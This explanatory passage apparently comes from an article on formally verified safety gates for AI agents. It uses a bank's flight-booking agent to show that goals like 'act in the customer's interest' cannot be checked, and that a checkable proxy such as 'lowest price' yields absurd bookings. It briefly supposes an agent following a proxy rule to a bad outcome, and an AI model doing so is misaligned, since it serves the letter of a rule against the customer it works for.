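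Now suppose the bank adds a second rule, "act in the customer's interest". The customer asks the agent to book a flight, and it finds a non-refundable one for £480 and a refundable one for £495. Which is better depends on how likely the customer is to cancel, and perhaps on a sick relative whom no record mentions. The gate has data only on the two prices. Engineers could substitute a rule that the gate can check, such as "choose the lowest price", but an agent following that rule would book a flight with a 19-hour stopover to save £3. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring only that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs, which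 doesn't exist yet.

The bank can still have the gate prompt the customer to choose between the two fares. Engineers can prove that the gate follows this rule, and it lets the customer judge which fare is in their interest.
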